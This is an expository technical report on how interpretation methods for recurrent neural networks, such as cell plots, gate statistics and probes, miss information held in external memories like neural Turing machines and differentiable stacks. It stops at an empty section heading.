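# Interpretation methods for recurrent neural networks and why they do not carry over directly to networks with external memory

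## What is an external memory, and how does it differ from an RNN's hidden state?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time, such as a sentence word by word, and carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. This vector, called the hidden state, is all that a standard RNN retains of what it has read. From about 2015, researchers developed many interpretation methods, which are ways of finding out what a trained RNN's hidden state stores, what procedure the network runs, and which inputs drive its outputs.

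An external memory is a store of vectors, separate from the hidden state, that a network changes through write operations and consults through read operations. Memory-augmented networks combine such a store with an RNN or, occasionally, a simpler network. Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, trace these designs back to the early 1990s, though the best-known versions date from 2014 to 2016. An interpretation method that examines only the hidden state can miss information in the external memory. How much this matters depends on what the memory holds and how the network accesses it, both of which vary considerably between designs.

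### The hidden state and the LSTM's cells

Joulin and Mikolov write the plain RNN in two lines:

$$h_t = \sigma(Ux_t + Rh_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = \mathrm{softmax}(Vh_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, and $y_t$ is the predicted probabilities for the next symbol. Training sets the weights in the matrices $U$, $R$ and $V$, which then stay the same at every step. The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Once the weights are set, $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ fully determine $h_t$ and $y_t$. Recording $h_{t-1}$ therefore captures everything about the earlier inputs that the network can still use.

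Plain RNNs are hard to train on long sequences. The error signal that adjusts the weights has to travel backwards through the steps, and Le (2019), in *Memory and attention in deep learning*, retraces the proof that it tends to shrink or grow exponentially with the number of steps it crosses. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's answer, in 1997, was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$. In the form Le gives:

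$$i_t = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)$$

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o)$$

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + U_c x_t + b_c)$$

$$c_t = f_t * c_{t-1} + i_t * \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t * \tanh(c_t)$$

The star stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. Each gate is a vector with one number between 0 and 1 per cell. The forget gate $f_t$ sets what fraction of its old value the cell keeps, so a gate value of 1 keeps everything, despite the gate's name. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate value $\tilde{c}_t$ enters the cell, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell appears in $h_t$.

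Suppose one cell holds 0.8. It will keep that value for as long as its forget gate stays at 1 and its input gate at 0. If its output gate is also at 0, the matching entry of $h_t$ is 0. So even in an ordinary LSTM, $h_t$ alone may not show what the network is storing. "Hidden state" here therefore means $h_t$ and $c_t$ together, except where the difference between them matters.

The cell state is thus already a kind of memory, and Le classes it as external because gates write to it and read from it and because it separates storage from computation. In *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) instead treat the LSTM as the case without external memory and remark in a footnote that it has an internal one. The mathematics doesn't settle which usage is right, and state-space models, a newer family of recurrent sequence models, make the distinction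 even harder to draw. Calling the LSTM's memory internal seems more helpful for interpretation, because gate number 7 acts on cell number 7 at every step, so an observer knows in advance where to look. In an external memory, an item can move, or the network computes anew at each step which cells it will read from or write to.

The two also differ in capacity. DuSell's thesis, *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023), uses the example of a string, then a marker, then the same string backwards. To predict the second half, an RNN must hold the whole first half in its hidden state when it reaches the marker, which a state of finite size cannot do beyond some length. Merrill's *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) describes how memory grows with input length $n$ in idealised networks, whose gates and squashing functions take only their extreme values. A simple RNN's memory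 stays constant, and an LSTM's grows with the logarithm of $n$. Logarithmic memory is enough to count to $n$, but it is far less than the $n$ bits needed to store an arbitrary string of $n$ binary symbols.

Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018) note in *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks* that an RNN can imitate a data structure inside its state vector, but only with a fractal encoding that requires ever finer numerical precision. Enlarging the hidden state is another option, but the number of trainable weights then grows with the square of its size, as Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019) point out in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness*. Adding cells to an external memory does not add weights. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) trained a network with a 100-unit controller and 17,162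 weights to copy sequences. Its memory had 128 cells of 20 numbers each, for a total of 2,560 numbers.

### The loop through the memory

The part of a memory-augmented network that processes the input and exchanges information with the memory is the controller. Wang and colleagues wrote its cycle in a general form, so that they could swap one memory for another and keep the rest of the network the same:

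$$h_t = \mathrm{LSTM}\big((x_t, r_{t-1}),\, h_{t-1}\big), \qquad o_t = (h_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$, the network concatenates the current input $x_t$ with the readout $r_{t-1}$, the vector it read from memory at the previous step. The controller takes in the result and updates its state. The network then writes to the memory and reads from it to get a new readout $r_t$. The output $o_t$ is the controller's state concatenated with $r_t$.

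Designs differ in how the readout reaches the output and in whether the network reads or writes first. DuSell and Chiang (2021), in *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Differentiable Nondeterministic Stacks*, compute the output from $h_t$ alone, so a new readout affects the predictions only one step later, after it has passed through the controller. *Learning Operations on a Stack with Neural Turing Machines* (2016) presents the step with the read first, whereas other designs write first. A researcher who records a network's activations therefore has to know which write a given readout already reflects.

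An external memory usually has no trainable parameters. *Learning Context-Free Languages with Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2020) notes that the stack in such a network "has no parameters of its own". Training changes only the controller and the connections to and from the memory. The rules of a stack are therefore known before training begins, but they don't reveal what a trained network uses the stack for.

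The controller does not have to be recurrent either. Graves and colleagues trained versions of their network with a feedforward controller, which carries nothing over between steps, and Hao and colleagues used a single linear layer. Joulin and Mikolov kept a hidden layer but set the recurrent matrix $R$ to zero in their experiments on artificial sequences, to isolate what the memory could do. In all of these networks, the controller receives information from the past only through the memory, so there is almost nothing to study in the hidden state from one step to the next.

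### Reading and writing in a neural Turing machine

The neural Turing machine (NTM) of Graves and colleagues has an array of $N$ cells, each holding a vector. A computer would read from one cell at a time. The NTM reads from all of them at once, in different degrees, because a hard choice between cells would give training no gradient, that is, no indication of how a small change in the choice would alter the error. With $M_t(i)$ for the contents of cell $i$, and $w_t(i)$ for the addressing weights, which are non-negative and sum to 1, the readout is a weighted sum:

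$$r_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\, M_t(i)$$

A write has two parts. First it erases, under the control of an erase vector $e_t$ with entries between 0 and 1, and then it adds an add vector $a_t$:

$$M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i) * \big(1 - w_t(i)\,e_t\big) + w_t(i)\,a_t$$

For example, a memory might have two cells that hold (1, 0) and (0, 0). The write weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the erase vector is (1, 1) and the add vector is (0, 1). Erasing multiplies the first cell by 1 − 0.9, which leaves (0.1, 0), and the second by 1 − 0.1, which leaves (0, 0). The write then adds 0.9 × (0, 1) to the first cell and 0.1 × (0, 1) to the second, so the memory holds (0.1, 0.9) and (0, 0.1). A read with the same weights returns 0.9 × (0.1, 0.9) + 0.1 × (0, 0.1) = (0.09, 0.82).

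If all the weight had been on the first cell, the write would have fully replaced its contents and the read would have returned (0, 1). With soft weights, a tenth of the old item remains in the first cell and a small fraction of the new item is written to the second. The read blends the two cells into (0.09, 0.82), and it is impossible to tell from that pair alone that two cells contributed.

The addressing weights come from a chain of four operations. The controller first emits a key vector $k_t$, and the NTM compares it with every cell by cosine similarity $K$. A softmax with a strength $\beta_t$ turns the similarities into weights:

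$$w^c_t(i) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta_t K(k_t, M_t(i))\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\beta_t K(k_t, M_t(j))\big)}$$

Next, a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1 blends this result with the weights of the previous step:

$$w^g_t = g_t\, w^c_t + (1 - g_t)\, w_{t-1}$$

The third operation shifts the blended weights along the array, typically by one cell left or right or not at all. Shifts can also be soft. Graves and colleagues give the example of a shift distribution of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which spreads a sharply focused weight over three neighbouring cells. The last operation counteracts this spreading by raising each weight to a power $\gamma_t \geq 1$ and rescaling, which favours the largest weights.

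If $g_t$ is 0, the network ignores the comparison with the key and starts from wherever it was reading or writing a step earlier. Graves and colleagues concluded that their copying network relied on this. After examining its reads and writes, they summarised its procedure roughly as follows. The network writes each incoming vector to the current cell and moves on by one, returns to the first cell at the end marker, then reads forward one cell at a time. As the network moves along the array, the addressing weights record its position, and these weights are part of neither the hidden state nor the cell contents. Graves and colleagues also remark that the procedure would not extend to long sequences without shifts relative to the previous weights.

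### Two ways to make a stack differentiable

A stack is a last-in, first-out store. A push puts an item on top, a pop removes the top item, and only the top item can be read. These operations are all-or-nothing, so a network trained by gradient descent needs a differentiable version. DuSell and Chiang group the existing versions into two types, superposition and stratification.

In the superposition design of Joulin and Mikolov, the controller computes probabilities for the possible actions, $a_t = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah_t)$, and the new stack is the average of the stacks that the actions would have produced. With $m_t(0)$ for the top level and $m_t(i)$ for the level at depth $i$:

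$$m_t(0) = a^{\text{push}}_t\, \sigma(Dh_t) + a^{\text{pop}}_t\, m_{t-1}(1) + a^{\text{no-op}}_t\, m_{t-1}(0)$$

Each deeper level likewise mixes the value from the level above (for a push), the value from the level below (for a pop) and its own old value. In the original version, each level held a single number and the network ran several stacks in parallel. Later versions store a vector at each level. The top one or two levels feed back into the hidden layer at the next step.

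Stratification, in the version of Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory*, leaves the stored vectors alone and softens their presence. Every item $V(i)$ has a strength $s_t(i)$ between 0 and 1, and DuSell and Chiang compare the items to cake layers of varying thickness. At each step the controller emits a pop amount $u_t$, a push amount $d_t$ and a new vector. The pop eats into the strengths from the top downwards until it has used up $u_t$. The new vector then goes on top with strength $d_t$:

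$$s_t(i) = \max\Big(0,\; s_{t-1}(i) - \max\big(0,\; u_t - \sum_{j=i+1}^{t-1} s_{t-1}(j)\big)\Big) \text{ for } i < t, \qquad s_t(t) = d_t$$

A read works its way down from the top until it has collected a total strength of 1:

$$r_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \min\Big(s_t(i),\; \max\big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{j=i+1}^{t} s_t(j)\big)\Big)\, V(i)$$

The same push and pop values give different results in the two designs. Suppose a stack holds item A on top of item B, both fully present, and the controller emits 0.7 for pushing a new item C and 0.3 for popping. Superposition treats the push and pop as alternatives, so the new top is 0.7 C + 0.3 B, which includes B because a pop would have exposed it. Stratification applies them in sequence. The pop lowers A's strength from 1 to 0.7, and the push then adds C with strength 0.7. Reading from the top down gives 0.7 C + 0.3 A.

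Grefenstette and colleagues argue that superposition compresses the stored information by mixing it across levels, so that the stack loses its unbounded capacity in practice. Joulin and Mikolov's own results lend this objection some support. On strings made of $n$ letters a, $m$ letters b and $n+m$ letters c, their stack network handled 43.3% of the tested lengths with soft actions, and all of them when the actions were rounded to all-or-nothing at test time. So the small errors of soft actions did build up, but rounding was enough to fix the problem on that task.

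In a stratified stack, the matrix of stored vectors only grows, because popped items remain in it unchanged with a strength of zero. The matrix therefore records everything the network has pushed, and anyone inspecting the memory also needs the strengths to tell what is currently on the stack.

### What the later designs add

The differentiable neural computer (DNC), published by Graves and others in 2016 as the NTM's successor, adds bookkeeping to the array of cells. According to Csordás and Schmidhuber, each cell has a usage counter that rises with writes and can fall after reads, and the network takes the cell with the lowest count when it needs a fresh one. An $N \times N$ link matrix records the order in which the network wrote to the cells, so it can read items back in that order or in reverse. The DNC writes before it reads.

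Csordás and Schmidhuber also found faults in the design, including one that matters for interpretation. Freeing a cell lowers its counter but doesn't erase its contents. A search by key can still find them, so a cell that counts as free may still affect the readout.

DuSell and Chiang's own stack moves even more work out of the controller. Their memory simulates a nondeterministic pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine that has a stack and can follow many courses of action at once. The memory module tracks both the automaton's states and its possible stacks. The controller supplies only weights for transitions, each conditional on the automaton's current state and top stack symbol. In the first version, the readout gave the controller information about the top symbol but not the state. This was a handicap when a string was followed by its mirror image with no marker between them, because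 the controller had no access to the state, which encoded a guess about which half the network was in. The 2021 version added the states to the readout.

Wang and colleagues compute their stack's action probabilities from the contents of the memory and the current input. The hidden state does not appear in this formula and supplies only the vector to push.

| Design | What sets the action | What the store holds | How a read finds its content |
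|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM cells (internal memory) | Gates computed from the previous $h$ and the input | One number per cell | Fixed position |
| Superposition stack, original | Probabilities computed from the hidden state | Mixtures of pushed values | Top one or two levels |
| Superposition stack, Wang's variant | Probabilities computed from memory and input | Mixtures of pushed vectors | Top level |
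| Stratification stack | Push and pop amounts from the controller | Every pushed vector, unchanged, with a strength | From the top down to a total strength of 1 |
| Nondeterministic stack | Transition weights from the controller, conditional on the automaton's state and top symbol | Weights over many possible stacks and states | Distribution over top symbols, later also over states |
| NTM | Keys, gates, shifts, erase and add vectors from the controller | Overwritable cells | By similarity to a key or by shifting from the previous place |
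| DNC | Controller signals together with usage counters | Overwritable cells, usage counts, order of writing | By similarity to a key or by order of writing |

### Configuration

All these designs require an observer to record the network's configuration, a term from automata theory. DuSell's thesis defines the configuration of a pushdown automaton as its position in the input, its current state and the full contents of its stack. In this report, a neural network's configuration is everything apart from the input that determines the next step: the hidden state, the contents of the memory and any addressing weights that carry over.

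Grefenstette and colleagues treat their stack and its controller as one large recurrent layer. Its state is the tuple $(h_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, (V_{t-1}, s_{t-1}))$, which contains the controller state, the last readout, and the stored vectors and their strengths. The readout is redundant because it can be recomputed from the vectors and strengths. An NTM's state includes the addressing weights of every read and write head, because the blending step uses them. A DNC's state also includes the usage counters and the link matrix.

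A good way to check whether such a list is complete is to ask which quantities need a starting value before the first step. *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018) observes that the original specification leaves open the initial memory, addressing weights and readout. Graves and colleagues say they reset the controller's state, the readouts and the memory at the start of each sequence, but they don't mention the addressing weights there, although the equations need them at the first step. More than a decade later, *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) still has to add an initialisation step for these weights.

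The literature also uses the word "configuration" more narrowly. In Merrill's *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019), the "configuration set" includes only the values of a hidden state. Hao and colleagues use "configuration" to mean a state, an input symbol and a single symbol popped from the stack. One transition of the machine depends on these three things, so their definition excludes the rest of the stack.

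An idealised network that reverses strings shows how much the symbols below the top of the stack matter. It pushes every symbol it reads. From the end marker onwards, it outputs the top symbol at each step and then pops it. Its controller needs only two states, one for storing and one for emitting. If the network reads a, b and the marker in one run, and c, b and the marker in another, then right after the marker the controller is in the emitting state and the readout is b in both runs. Both runs output b next, and the pop then exposes a in the first run and c in the second, so the following outputs differ. Copying the hidden state and the readout from one run into the other right after the marker would change nothing, because they were already identical.

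## Did research on interpreting RNNs leave external memory out?

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers had developed many interpretation methods for RNNs but had paid little attention to networks with external memory. They criticised the existing work on these networks for only guessing at what a network had learned, based on "shallow, single-case visualization without any further verification".

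Papers from 2015 to 2020 on interpreting RNNs mostly neglected external memory, although work on networks with stacks is a partial exception. The criticism about single examples is too harsh on at least one of the papers it covers, and much of it applies equally to work on ordinary RNNs.

### What interpreters of RNNs examined

Researchers were studying the internal workings of recurrent networks well before 2015. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, recall that Elman trained small RNNs on artificial sentences around 1990 and found that clustering words by their hidden states produced groups that matched lexical categories. Yet Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, complained that many people were modifying the LSTM and few were trying to understand what it represents. The studies of RNNs that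 Wang and colleagues cite date from 2015 to 2018, so the oldest was only about four years old at the time.

To find out what the hidden state stores, Karpathy and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They then searched the LSTMs for cells with interpretable behaviour, such as cells that switch on inside quotation marks. Their review of related work mentions external memory, listing Joulin and Mikolov's stacks and the memory array of Graves and colleagues, but they chose to focus on the LSTM "due to its widespread popularity and a proven track record". That choice seems reasonable, since the stack paper had come out that same year.

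Later interactive tools also focused on the hidden state. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) draws each entry of the hidden state as a line over time. The user selects a stretch of text and a threshold, and the tool picks out the entries that stay above the threshold throughout. It then searches the dataset for other stretches in which the same entries are high and lists the 50 best matches. As a first test, Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM on parentheses nested up to four levels deep. The LSTM had no stack, although nesting is a standard reason for giving a network one. When they selected a fragment at the fourth level, the matches were other fragments at that level.

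Strobelt and colleagues point out that their tool needs only a vector that changes over time. It would therefore work on the top item of a stack, or one cell of an NTM, as well as on a hidden state. None of their use cases, which range from newspaper text to guitar chords and DNA, involves a network with external memory. The tool also relies on each entry in the vector keeping its meaning from one step to the next. This is doubtful for a stack, because a push can move every item down a level.

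Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) present a second tool, RNNVis, in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*. The "memories" of the title are hidden states. For each word, the tool estimates the average change that reading it causes in each hidden unit, then groups the units and words that go together. In one case study, a network had learned to classify restaurant reviews, but the display left out many negative words such as "bad" and "worst". This led an expert to suspect a problem, and the data turned out to contain about three times as many positive reviews as negative ones. Retraining on balanced data raised test accuracy from 88.6% to 91.9%. Of the four other experts who tried RNNVis, two suggested extending it to memory networks, which Ming and colleagues left to future work.

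In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) isolated individual cells from trained LSTMs, fed each one a sudden step or a sine wave, and measured how strongly and quickly it responded. They mention one design with a memory component, the MAC (memory, attention and composition) cell, as an example of an interpretable architecture, but analyse only LSTMs.

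Other researchers asked what procedure an RNN runs. They usually group the network's hidden states into a finite set and read the transitions between the groups as an automaton. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks*, review this work and suggest that external memory makes a network easier to interpret, since the neural part has less to do. They test only a milder separation than external memory, in which a recurrent layer holds the memory and a feedforward layer computes the answer. When this network added decimal numbers, only two recurrent units were active, and both dealt with the carry. A comparable RNN without the separate layer used ten units, only one of which had a clear meaning. This makes the suggestion plausible, although a carry is much simpler than the contents of most external memories.

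To find which inputs drive a network's output, some researchers deleted words until the answer changed, and others computed a relevance score for every word. Wang and colleagues cite several such studies, mainly on sentiment analysis and machine translation, but none on a memory-augmented network.

The survey by Belinkov and Glass offers a check that doesn't depend on Wang and colleagues' reading of the literature. Its table lists about forty studies that looked for linguistic information in neural networks, along with the component each one examined. These components include hidden states, gates, attention weights, and vectors that represent words or sentences, but none is an external memory. However, the survey covers only language processing, and researchers tested memory-augmented networks mostly on copying, sorting and similar exercises. The table is therefore weaker evidence that research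 left external memory out than a survey of all sequence models with the same gap would be.

Three studies in the table come close to studying external memory. They examine attention weights in machine translation, where the network keeps the hidden state from every input word and the weights determine how much it reads from each state for each output word. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, calls these stored states memory slots. The weights resemble the read weights of an NTM, and researchers plotted them routinely. But an attention network of this kind doesn't control how it writes to memory. Each input word adds one vector, which then doesn't change, so an observer always knows which word a slot belongs to.

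### What the papers on memory designs offered

Most of the evidence about what memory-augmented networks do internally came from the papers that introduced them, and it was largely plots. Graves and colleagues trained their NTM on five tasks and, for each, showed where it wrote and read on example inputs. They often word their interpretations tentatively, writing that they "believe" the copying network follows a certain procedure and "postulate" that another network keeps counts.

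Some of these analyses examined in detail how the network used its memory. In one task, the network received a list of items, each made of three binary vectors, then one of those items again as a query, and had to output the next item in the list. In the test episode that Graves and colleagues examined, the NTM accessed the correct cells directly. It had also written a vector to memory at every separator between items, and after the query it searched for the vector stored just after the queried item. They inferred that the network stores a compressed summary of each item, finds the summary by similarity, and moves one cell along to reach the next item. This inference fits the details well but rests on a single episode.

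The counting hypothesis came from a task in which the probability of the next bit depended on the previous five. The NTM returned to the same memory location whenever the same five bits recurred, and it wrote clearly opposed vectors there depending on whether a one or a zero followed. Graves and colleagues suggested that one wrong prediction occurred because the network had read the location for 01111 when the preceding bits were 01101.

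The sorting task is the clearest exception to Wang and colleagues' criticism. The network received 20 vectors, each with a random priority, and had to output the 16 with the highest priorities in order. The plots suggested that a vector's priority determined where the network wrote it. To test this, Graves and colleagues fitted a linear function of priority to the observed write locations, and the fitted locations closely matched the real ones. The network then read the cells in increasing order. The fit is modest verification, because a linear function has too few parameters to closely match 20 arbitrary locations. But Graves and colleagues didn't move an item in memory to see whether its place in the output changed, which would have been a stronger test.

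Work on ordinary RNNs had much the same weakness. Belinkov and Glass list the limited, often qualitative evaluation of visualisations among the main gaps in their field. Strobelt and colleagues say that LSTMVis can help users form a hypothesis but can't confirm it, and they checked one hypothesis numerically outside the tool. Wang and colleagues improved on single examples by averaging over 500 inputs and checking whether similar contents formed clusters, but they still judged the clusters by eye.

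### How far "neglect" is accurate

Research on neural networks with stacks goes back further than Wang and colleagues' account suggests. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) traces these networks to work by Giles and others in 1989, and researchers were already extracting automata from them in the early 1990s. Belinkov and Glass cite a 1992 paper by Das and others from this line of work, but only in a list of studies on which formal languages neural networks can learn. In 2018, a year before Wang and colleagues published, Hao and colleagues examined how trained networks used their stacks. Wang and colleagues cite neither the early work nor the 2018 study, so part of the neglect they report comes from their limited coverage of the literature.

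The claim that research on interpreting RNNs left external memory out is most accurate for the general-purpose methods and tools of about 2015 to 2018. Their developers designed them for hidden states and tried them on networks without external memory, even when they knew such memories existed or said the tool could handle other vectors. The claim also seems fair for the NTM and its relatives, where most of the analysis came from the networks' designers. It is overstated for stacks, because a small literature on them existed within the study of formal languages, though the people who built tools for language models made little use of it.

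### Possible reasons

Researchers who did interpretation work gave two reasons why external memory was left out. Karpathy and colleagues chose the LSTM because it was popular and had proved effective. Wang and colleagues blamed the variety of memory designs, which made it hard to compare networks and to isolate what the memory contributed. These designs differ in ways that affect interpretation. A plot of read positions is informative for an NTM but not for a stack that always returns its top item. LSTMVis, by contrast, could handle a plain RNN or an LSTM without modification.

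Other sources document drawbacks of the architectures, but it is an inference that these discouraged researchers from interpreting them. According to the *Survey on Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2023), an external memory makes a network harder to implement and increases the computation needed to train it. *Neural Attention Memory* (2023) reports that people consider these networks impractical outside algorithmic tasks, partly because of computationally demanding additions such as the DNC's link matrix. The NTM that learned to copy was small, so computing demands alone can't have kept researchers from studying small examples. The lack of practical use seems a better explanation, since there was less reason to interpret a network that nobody relied on.

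The simplicity of the NTM's tasks supports the same conclusion. *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) describes the NTM's results as "noticeably elementary" compared with those of Pointer Networks, another architecture of the period, especially in the size of the problems. Graves and colleagues called their own experiments preliminary. Karpathy and colleagues wanted to move beyond such tasks. Earlier work had shown on toy problems that LSTMs could store information for a long time, and they wanted to learn whether the same mechanisms arise in networks trained on real text and code. That aim would have steered them away from the NTM even if it had been more popular.

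Researchers may also have thought external memory was easy enough to read without special methods. Graves and colleagues argued that, with a feedforward controller, the pattern of reads and writes is usually easier to interpret than the internal state of an RNN. If others agreed, they may have been content to plot the reads and writes. This is conjecture, as none of the interpretation papers gives this reason.

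Finally, the field moved to transformers, which process sequences with attention instead of a recurrent state. Baroni observed in June 2019 that the most successful language models had already dropped recurrent connections. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) explains that passing information from one state to the next becomes largely redundant once a network can access a large window of its earlier states through attention. This shift came too late to explain the choices made in 2015 and 2016, but it may well have drawn researchers away from recurrent networks of every kind just as Wang and colleagues were asking for more work on their memories.

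## What do cell plots, gate statistics and probes miss when memory is external?

An ordinary RNN keeps all its information about earlier inputs in its hidden state, and each unit of that state keeps the same role because its weights are fixed after training. Plots of single cells, gate statistics and probes (small models that predict a chosen variable from a network's internal vectors) each rely on at least one of these facts, but neither holds for a network with external memory.

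### Plots of cells and gates

Karpathy and colleagues displayed each interpretable LSTM cell they found by colouring the characters of a text according to the cell's value. Besides the quotation-mark cells mentioned earlier, they found one that starts each line at a high value and falls slowly until the next line break, so it tracks line length. In program code, other cells were active inside comments or inside the brackets that follow an "if".

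One quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though training propagated errors back through only 100 characters and so could not directly teach the network longer dependencies. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones.

Karpathy and colleagues also measured the fraction of time each gate was nearly closed (left-saturated, with a value below 0.1) or nearly open (right-saturated, with a value above 0.9). Several forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time, so their cells kept their values for long periods. No forget gate was consistently left-saturated, which would have meant that its cell ignored the past. In the first layer, most gates stayed between the two thresholds, and the researchers could not explain why.

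The 0.9 threshold is rather loose for judging long memory. A forget gate that stays at 0.91 counts as right-saturated, yet after 50 steps its cell retains less than 1% of the original value. A gate would have to stay at about 0.997 for its cell to keep half of a value for 230 steps without new input. The statistics therefore show which cells tend to keep their values, but not for how long.

In a network with an external memory, the controller's gates may reveal very little about storage. An NTM can keep an item in memory for hundreds of steps while every forget gate in its controller is at 0, and a feedforward controller has no forget gates to measure. The memory's closest equivalent to a forget gate is the factor $1 - w_t(i)\,e_t$, by which a write multiplies the old contents of cell $i$. The LSTM's gates inspired Graves and colleagues to split each write into erasing and adding, so it would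 be natural to compute the same saturation statistics for this factor. For an NTM, these would show which cells tend to keep their contents from one step to the next. They would be misleading for a superposition stack, because a push moves every item down a level, which changes the contents of every level without losing any of the items.

Wang and colleagues applied the saturation measure to the controllers of a stack network and an NTM that had learned to reverse sequences. In both, the gates changed sharply at the end marker, which shows that the controllers respond to it. But the change would look the same whatever sequence the memory held.

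### Diagnostic classifiers and memory signatures

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema tried both kinds of plot before proposing an alternative. Their network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM with a single state vector, here of 15 numbers. It read bracketed sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and predicted the result.

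Two of the 15 units changed sharply whenever the calculation switched from adding to subtracting, but the output weights showed that one of them had hardly any direct effect on the prediction. Hupkes and colleagues also objected more generally that nobody can inspect cells by hand over many examples, so conclusions from plots tend to be qualitative and to cover only a small part of what the network does. They added that plots of single cells miss a variable spread over several cells and are hard to read when one cell encodes several variables.

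Their alternative, the diagnostic classifier, is a probe that tests a hypothesis about the network's procedure. The researcher works out what value a variable should have after each symbol if the hypothesis is right, then runs the trained network on many inputs and records its hidden state at every step. The researcher then trains a separate model to predict the variable from the recorded states. Hupkes and colleagues used a linear model so that it would read out information rather than compute it.

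They compared two procedures. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and keeps the unfinished outer results on a stack. A cumulative strategy keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. In the example above, once the network has read the 3, the recursive strategy should have 2 − 3 = −1, the value of the inner bracket, while the cumulative strategy should have 5 − 2 + 3 = 6, because the minus sign in front of the outer bracket reverses the signs inside it.

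The cumulative strategy fitted much better. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between the predicted and expected values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. Even the wrong strategy should show some correlation, since both reach the same final result. Another classifier predicted whether the network should be adding or subtracting, with an accuracy between 0.98 and 1.0 for expressions with up to five numbers and 0.93 for those with nine.

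The classifiers did poorly on right-branching expressions, where brackets open one inside another towards the end. The decoded totals also changed smoothly at every symbol, while the true totals jump at each number and otherwise stay the same. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU only roughly approximates the cumulative strategy.

Not every probe requires a hypothesis about the network's procedure. In *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018) measured how much of the past input can be recovered from the state. They trained one decoder for each combination of layer and distance into the past. A decoder for distance 2, for example, predicts the character the network read two steps earlier. The decoders' accuracies together form the network's memory signature.

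In a GRU trained on Shakespeare, recall fell steadily with distance, at a different rate for each character. How well the state retained a character had little to do with how well the network predicted it. The network was relatively poor at predicting "q" but retained it well, and the reverse was true of "y". Recall rose significantly when Koppula and colleagues increased the state size from 80 to 640. In a four-layer network, recall was lower in the deeper layers. Doubling the depth of the decoders for the upper two layers improved recall by less than 5%, so the decline is probably only in small part due to encodings that were too complex for the original decoders.

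### Contents the controller does not hold

Hupkes and colleagues treat low probe accuracy as a sign that the hidden state does not represent a variable. For a GRU, low accuracy is also evidence that the network no longer has the information, because the hidden state is the only place to store it. This second inference is invalid for a network with external memory, since the information may be stored there instead.

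The idealised string-reversing network described earlier has a controller with one state for storing and another for emitting. After the network reads three bits, its stack can hold any of eight strings, from 000 to 111, but the controller is in the storing state in all eight cases. A probe that reads the controller's state therefore receives the same input each time and must produce the same output. If the strings are equally likely, it will predict the string correctly one time in eight and any given bit half the time, which is no better than guessing. A more powerful probe or more training data would not help. Cell plots and gate statistics taken at that moment would also be identical for all eight strings.

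Adding the readout to the probe's input reveals the top item on the stack, which is the third bit. The probe still cannot recover the first two bits, so its chance of identifying the whole string rises to only one in four. With $n$ bits, the stack can hold $2^n$ different strings, but the controller and readout together still reveal only one bit.

In trained networks, a probe will often recover some recent inputs from an LSTM controller, because nothing in training forces the controller to discard a symbol it has just pushed onto the stack. This partial success may be more misleading than a complete failure. A memory signature of the controller might show recall fading after five or six steps, as in an ordinary LSTM, even though the stack holds the entire sequence.

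The arithmetic experiment could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a stack-augmented network solved (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) recursively. While it worked on 2 − 3, the 5 would be on the stack, beneath a starting value of 0 for the enclosing bracket. Neither the controller nor the top item would need to contain the 5. A diagnostic classifier trained on the controller would then fail to find this intermediate result, and a researcher might wrongly reject the recursive strategy.

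The controller may be the wrong place to look for the network's decisions. In Wang and colleagues' stack, the action probabilities depend on the stack and the input but not directly on the hidden state, so two runs with the same hidden state and input can take different actions if their stacks differ. The hidden state influences later actions only through the transformed copy that the network pushes. A researcher can see when this network pops by recording the action probabilities directly, without a probe.

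### Information that has only just arrived

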